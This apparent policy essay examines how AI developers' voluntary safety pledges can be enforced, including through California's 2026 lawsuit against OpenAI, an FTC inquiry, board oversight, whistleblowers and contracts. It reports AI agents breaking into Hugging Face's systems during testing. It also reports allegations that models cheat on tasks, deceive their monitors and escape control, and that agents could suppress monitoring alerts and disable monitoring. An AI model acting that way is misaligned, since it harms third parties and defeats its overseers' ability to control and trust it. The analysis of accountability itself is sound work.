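*Do AI Companies Make Good on Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) graded all sixteen companies on the eight commitments, using a detailed rubric and the companies' own disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was only a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored 0% on it.

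A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence that the company had kept its promise. Nobody had the job of investigating further, and the administration that collected the promises left office in January 2025. The scores also provide little information about dangers that the commitments hardly addressed. OpenAI scored 83% about a year before its agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

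The pledges companies made at Seoul in 2024 were easier to check because each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI already had one, and Google DeepMind published its own just before the Seoul meeting. Magic and Naver followed that summer. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, G42, Cohere and xAI published theirs in February 2025, apparently because of the deadline.

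xAI's document was only a draft. The company said it would revise it within three months, missed that date and published the final version in August. Six of the twenty companies that eventually signed, including Mistral AI and Z.ai, had neither a framework on METR's list by December 2025 nor a narrower document like those of IBM and Samsung. The pledge contained no penalty for them.

Even a company with a framework can be hard to hold to the rest of the pledge. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking the pledge by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was honouring its commitments, and the lawmakers had no way to take the matter further.

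The Seoul signatories also pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. Anthropic's 2026 policy is in tension with this pledge, since it lets the company go ahead in some cases on the grounds that its rivals are careless. Anthropic could answer that the pledge leaves each company to set its own thresholds. No government seems to have publicly asked for an explanation.

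President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the newest pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. The Accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, so it asks for some of the checks that the 2023 commitments lacked. An auditor could find a breach that outsiders would not notice.

The Accord is voluntary and courts cannot enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding". He said he would name someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force". It is unclear what Clayton could do if a company hired a lenient auditor or ignored a strict one.

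### California's suit against OpenAI

Laws that cover every business can apply to a developer even if it has signed no agreement. California Attorney General Rob Bonta told The San Francisco Standard that, for OpenAI, "all antitrust laws apply, all consumer protection laws apply, all criminal laws apply" (*California puts OpenAI on notice about 'serious concerns' with ChatGPT's safety*, 2025).

On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes this as the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks. The claims below are allegations that he still has to prove.

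Bonta makes two claims, neither directly under SB 53. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. A violation of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice, so he could use an SB 53 violation to support this claim, but press accounts of the complaint don't mention it.

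The second claim is that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a community shares. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports the state's argument that unsafe tests could harm companies, public bodies and people online more than they benefit society.

The disputed statements are mostly about how OpenAI ran its tests. Bonta alleges that the company assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He also calls OpenAI's wider promises about safety and security deceptive. He writes that the company in fact developed models that cheat on tasks, try to deceive their monitors and attack third parties, as quoted in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI,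 Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. IBTimes UK points out that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial, and OpenAI may still have been investigating others. But in September the company had promised to err on the side of disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain", so it will have to explain the gap of more than 50.

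Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling his investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). His office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", saying that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

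OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working with Bonta's office. The fact that other labs face the same challenge may help against the nuisance claim, because it could suggest that OpenAI was not unusually careless. It helps much less against the deception claim, because if OpenAI said that it watched its tests constantly and it didn't, the statement was false regardless of what happened at Anthropic or Meta.

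### What the state wants, and what it could cost

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and make its testing safe. He also asks that OpenAI return any money or property it obtained improperly and surrender any profits from the alleged violations, and that each defendant pay a penalty of $2,500 per violation. The named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it oversees.

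The total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted 80 incidents against both defendants, the penalties would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000, which is less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If it instead counted one million Californians who received a misleading statement, the penalties could reach $5 billion.

The second method is realistic. In 2022, a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, under the Unfair Competition Law and a related false advertising law, for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The penalty was $1,250 per violation, so the court accepted roughly 240,000 violations. But the company had sent marketing material to doctors and patients, and it may be harder to count the people misled by a blog post about AI testing.

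A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than any of these sums, because OpenAI couldn't rewrite the order as it can its own framework, and ignoring it would be contempt. But a judge would have to decide what safe testing requires, and would face some of the same difficulties that developers face when they write their own rules.

Bonta repeated his accusations in his newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). However, no court seems to have ruled on either claim by the end of that month.

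### How a voluntary statement can become evidence of deception

In an invented example, a developer voluntarily makes this promise on its website about alarms from its monitors: "A trained employee reviews every alarm within an hour, day and night." Its records later show that nobody reviewed alarms at weekends.

The state would have to prove that the company made the statement to the public and that the statement was likely to mislead a reasonable person about something that mattered to them. Under California's law, the Attorney General doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a particular customer lost money. The weekend records would be strong evidence for the state.

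A deception claim is weaker when the company's statement is vague, describes an aim or promises future action. "Safety is our highest priority" is probably too vague to prove false. "We aim to review every alarm within an hour" is true if the company is really trying. If a company says "We will introduce weekend reviews next year" and doesn't, that does not by itself show that the promise was deceptive when the company made it. Evidence that managers had already cancelled the plan would be much stronger.

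The company can also change its plan openly. The law of deception can punish a company for secretly departing from its published plan, but it usually doesn't prevent the company from publishing a worse one. If the company announces on Friday that weekend reviews will stop, and stops them on Saturday, it has probably deceived nobody. Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause is a real example, because the company announced the new policy openly.

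Bonta's nuisance claim doesn't depend on a promise, so OpenAI couldn't have avoided it by promising less. But California courts require an interference with public rights to be substantial and unreasonable. According to Xinhua, Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets and no other customer-facing systems. The state points to the danger of attacks on power grids and hospitals. It will have to persuade a court that such a risk is enough, or that the incidents so far did more damage than they seem to have done.

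### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. An FTC official confirmed the inquiry to Reuters on 30 September 2026. Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The FTC does not seem to have publicly accused any of the companies of breaking the law.

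The FTC's test for deception is similar to California's. A statement or omission must be likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and important enough to affect their choices. A business that bought access to a model because of a false claim about its safety testing would fit this test well. Someone who never used the model but feared an attack on the local hospital would fit it less well, because the test is about consumers' decisions.

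The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It can negotiate an order, often lasting 20 years, and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook agreed to such an order after the FTC accused it in 2011 of breaking its privacy promises. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order. Once the order was in place, Facebook could no longer remove the obligation by editing its website, as a company can with a voluntary plan.

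The same route could turn a developer's statement about monitoring into a lasting duty to monitor. But this route is slow. Facebook paid eight years after it was first accused, while frontier developers release a major model every few months.

### Whether liability discourages honest publication

SB 53's penalties already give developers a reason to write vague promises. The law of deception could also discourage them from describing what they do now, since a company that never described its monitoring can't be accused of lying about it. The public could then know less, and the companies held liable could be those that had tried to be open.

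Bonta's complaint gives this argument some support. It draws on OpenAI's own disclosures, including an October report that internally deployed agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A rival developer's lawyers could easily cite the complaint as a reason not to publish a similar report.

But OpenAI published that report after Bonta had announced his investigation and served a subpoena, and it introduced its policy of disclosing more incidents while under investigation. Legal risk evidently didn't stop the company from disclosing incidents, and may even have made further disclosure seem safer than letting someone else find them. Staying silent was also risky, because the state is using the undisclosed incidents against OpenAI.

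The argument is strongest for specific promises about future safeguards, which a company could leave out without hiding anything that has already happened. It is much weaker for honest reports of failures, because a company that writes "our monitor missed 8 of 100 planted flaws" has admitted a weakness without deceiving anybody. Regulators could make the difference clearer by promising not to treat a prompt, accurate report as a violation in itself, though they could still bring a case over the conduct it describes.

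Privacy policies are a rough precedent. The FTC has brought cases over broken privacy promises since the late 1990s, and companies have kept publishing policies, though California has required commercial websites that collect residents' personal information to post one since 2004. Many of these policies are long and loosely worded. This history suggests that liability for broken promises needs to be paired with a duty to publish, and that even the two together won't guarantee clear promises.

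### Directors and trustees

People inside a company can act before a release, when a court usually can't. OpenAI's directors can reverse its leaders' decisions about a model, and a 2025 agreement with California gives legal backing to some of this internal oversight. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, approved OpenAI's corporate restructuring in return for binding security commitments, including an internal committee that reviews each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. The committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own thresholds would permit it.

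This agreement comes closer to meeting the four conditions for a binding commitment than any of the pledges. A reader can tell whether the committee exists and has the required powers, the Attorney General can demand information and go to court, and OpenAI can't change the terms alone. But the agreement mainly requires a procedure, so a committee that reviewed every model would comply even if it approved all of them.

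The power to enforce the agreement also belongs to officials. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, could only ask Bonta to revisit it, which it did by letter in May 2026 (Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) gives its reasons). Bonta's November suit makes two claims, neither of them for breach of the agreement. The committee is not publicly known to have overruled OpenAI's leaders on a release, though it may have changed decisions in private.

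In the best-known use of a board's power at a frontier developer, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was chief executive again within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left the board. The board had the legal authority to remove him, but it also needed the company to keep working afterwards.

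Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose a majority of the company's directors, could face a similar problem because a large enough majority of shareholders can change its powers without the trustees' consent. There is no public record of the Trust using its appointments to stop a release. It also did not prevent the company from dropping its promise to pause, though the trustees may have agreed with that change.

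### Staff who report a breach

Employees are often the first to know when a company departs from its plan. They can tell a manager, the board or a regulator, and at Anthropic they can report a breach of the company's policy anonymously. But ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal conduct, so an employee who tells a journalist that a developer broke a voluntary promise may not be protected.

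In an open letter in June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, asked companies to accept anonymous reports and to stop using agreements that prevent criticism. A month earlier, journalists had revealed that OpenAI could threaten departing staff with the loss of their vested shares if they refused to sign such an agreement. OpenAI apologised and dropped the terms.

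That was a success for the people who spoke up, though it changed how OpenAI treats its staff rather than a decision about a model. Bonta alleges that the company still discourages employees from raising safety concerns. If he can prove this, it would suggest that the change didn't go far enough. His office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, which gives employees an alternative to the press.

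Staff also have power because they are hard to replace. In 2023, OpenAI's employees used this power to bring back their chief executive by threatening to leave. A developer's staff could make the same threat over a broken safety promise, but only if enough of them learned of the breach in time and cared more about it than about the release.

### Contracts with customers and governments

A contract can make a developer's voluntary safety plan legally binding. For example, a hospital group could refuse to buy a model unless the developer agreed to follow a dated version of its safety framework, report incidents within three days and let an auditor check its compliance. If the developer later published a weaker framework, it would still have to follow the earlier version for the hospitals.

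Few customers have the bargaining power or the expertise to ask for this. Standard terms for business software usually limit the seller's liability, often to about a year's fees. A customer that pays $200,000 a year might therefore recover at most $200,000 after a failure that cost it millions. Losing a large enough customer could be a bigger threat to the developer than paying damages.

Governments are better placed because they buy on a large scale and can employ specialists to check what they are getting. They could require the same safeguards from every bidder, so no developer would lose the contract by being careful. But a government that badly wants the most capable model may be reluctant to reject it, and can easily agree to drop the safety clauses it asked for.

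No frontier developer is publicly known to have lost a contract or paid damages for failing to follow its safety framework, though some may have, since such disputes can remain confidential. A contract also does little for anyone who hasn't signed it, and a developer's systems can harm people who aren't its customers. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, for example, a contract promising a hospital better monitoring would have given Hugging Face no right to complain.
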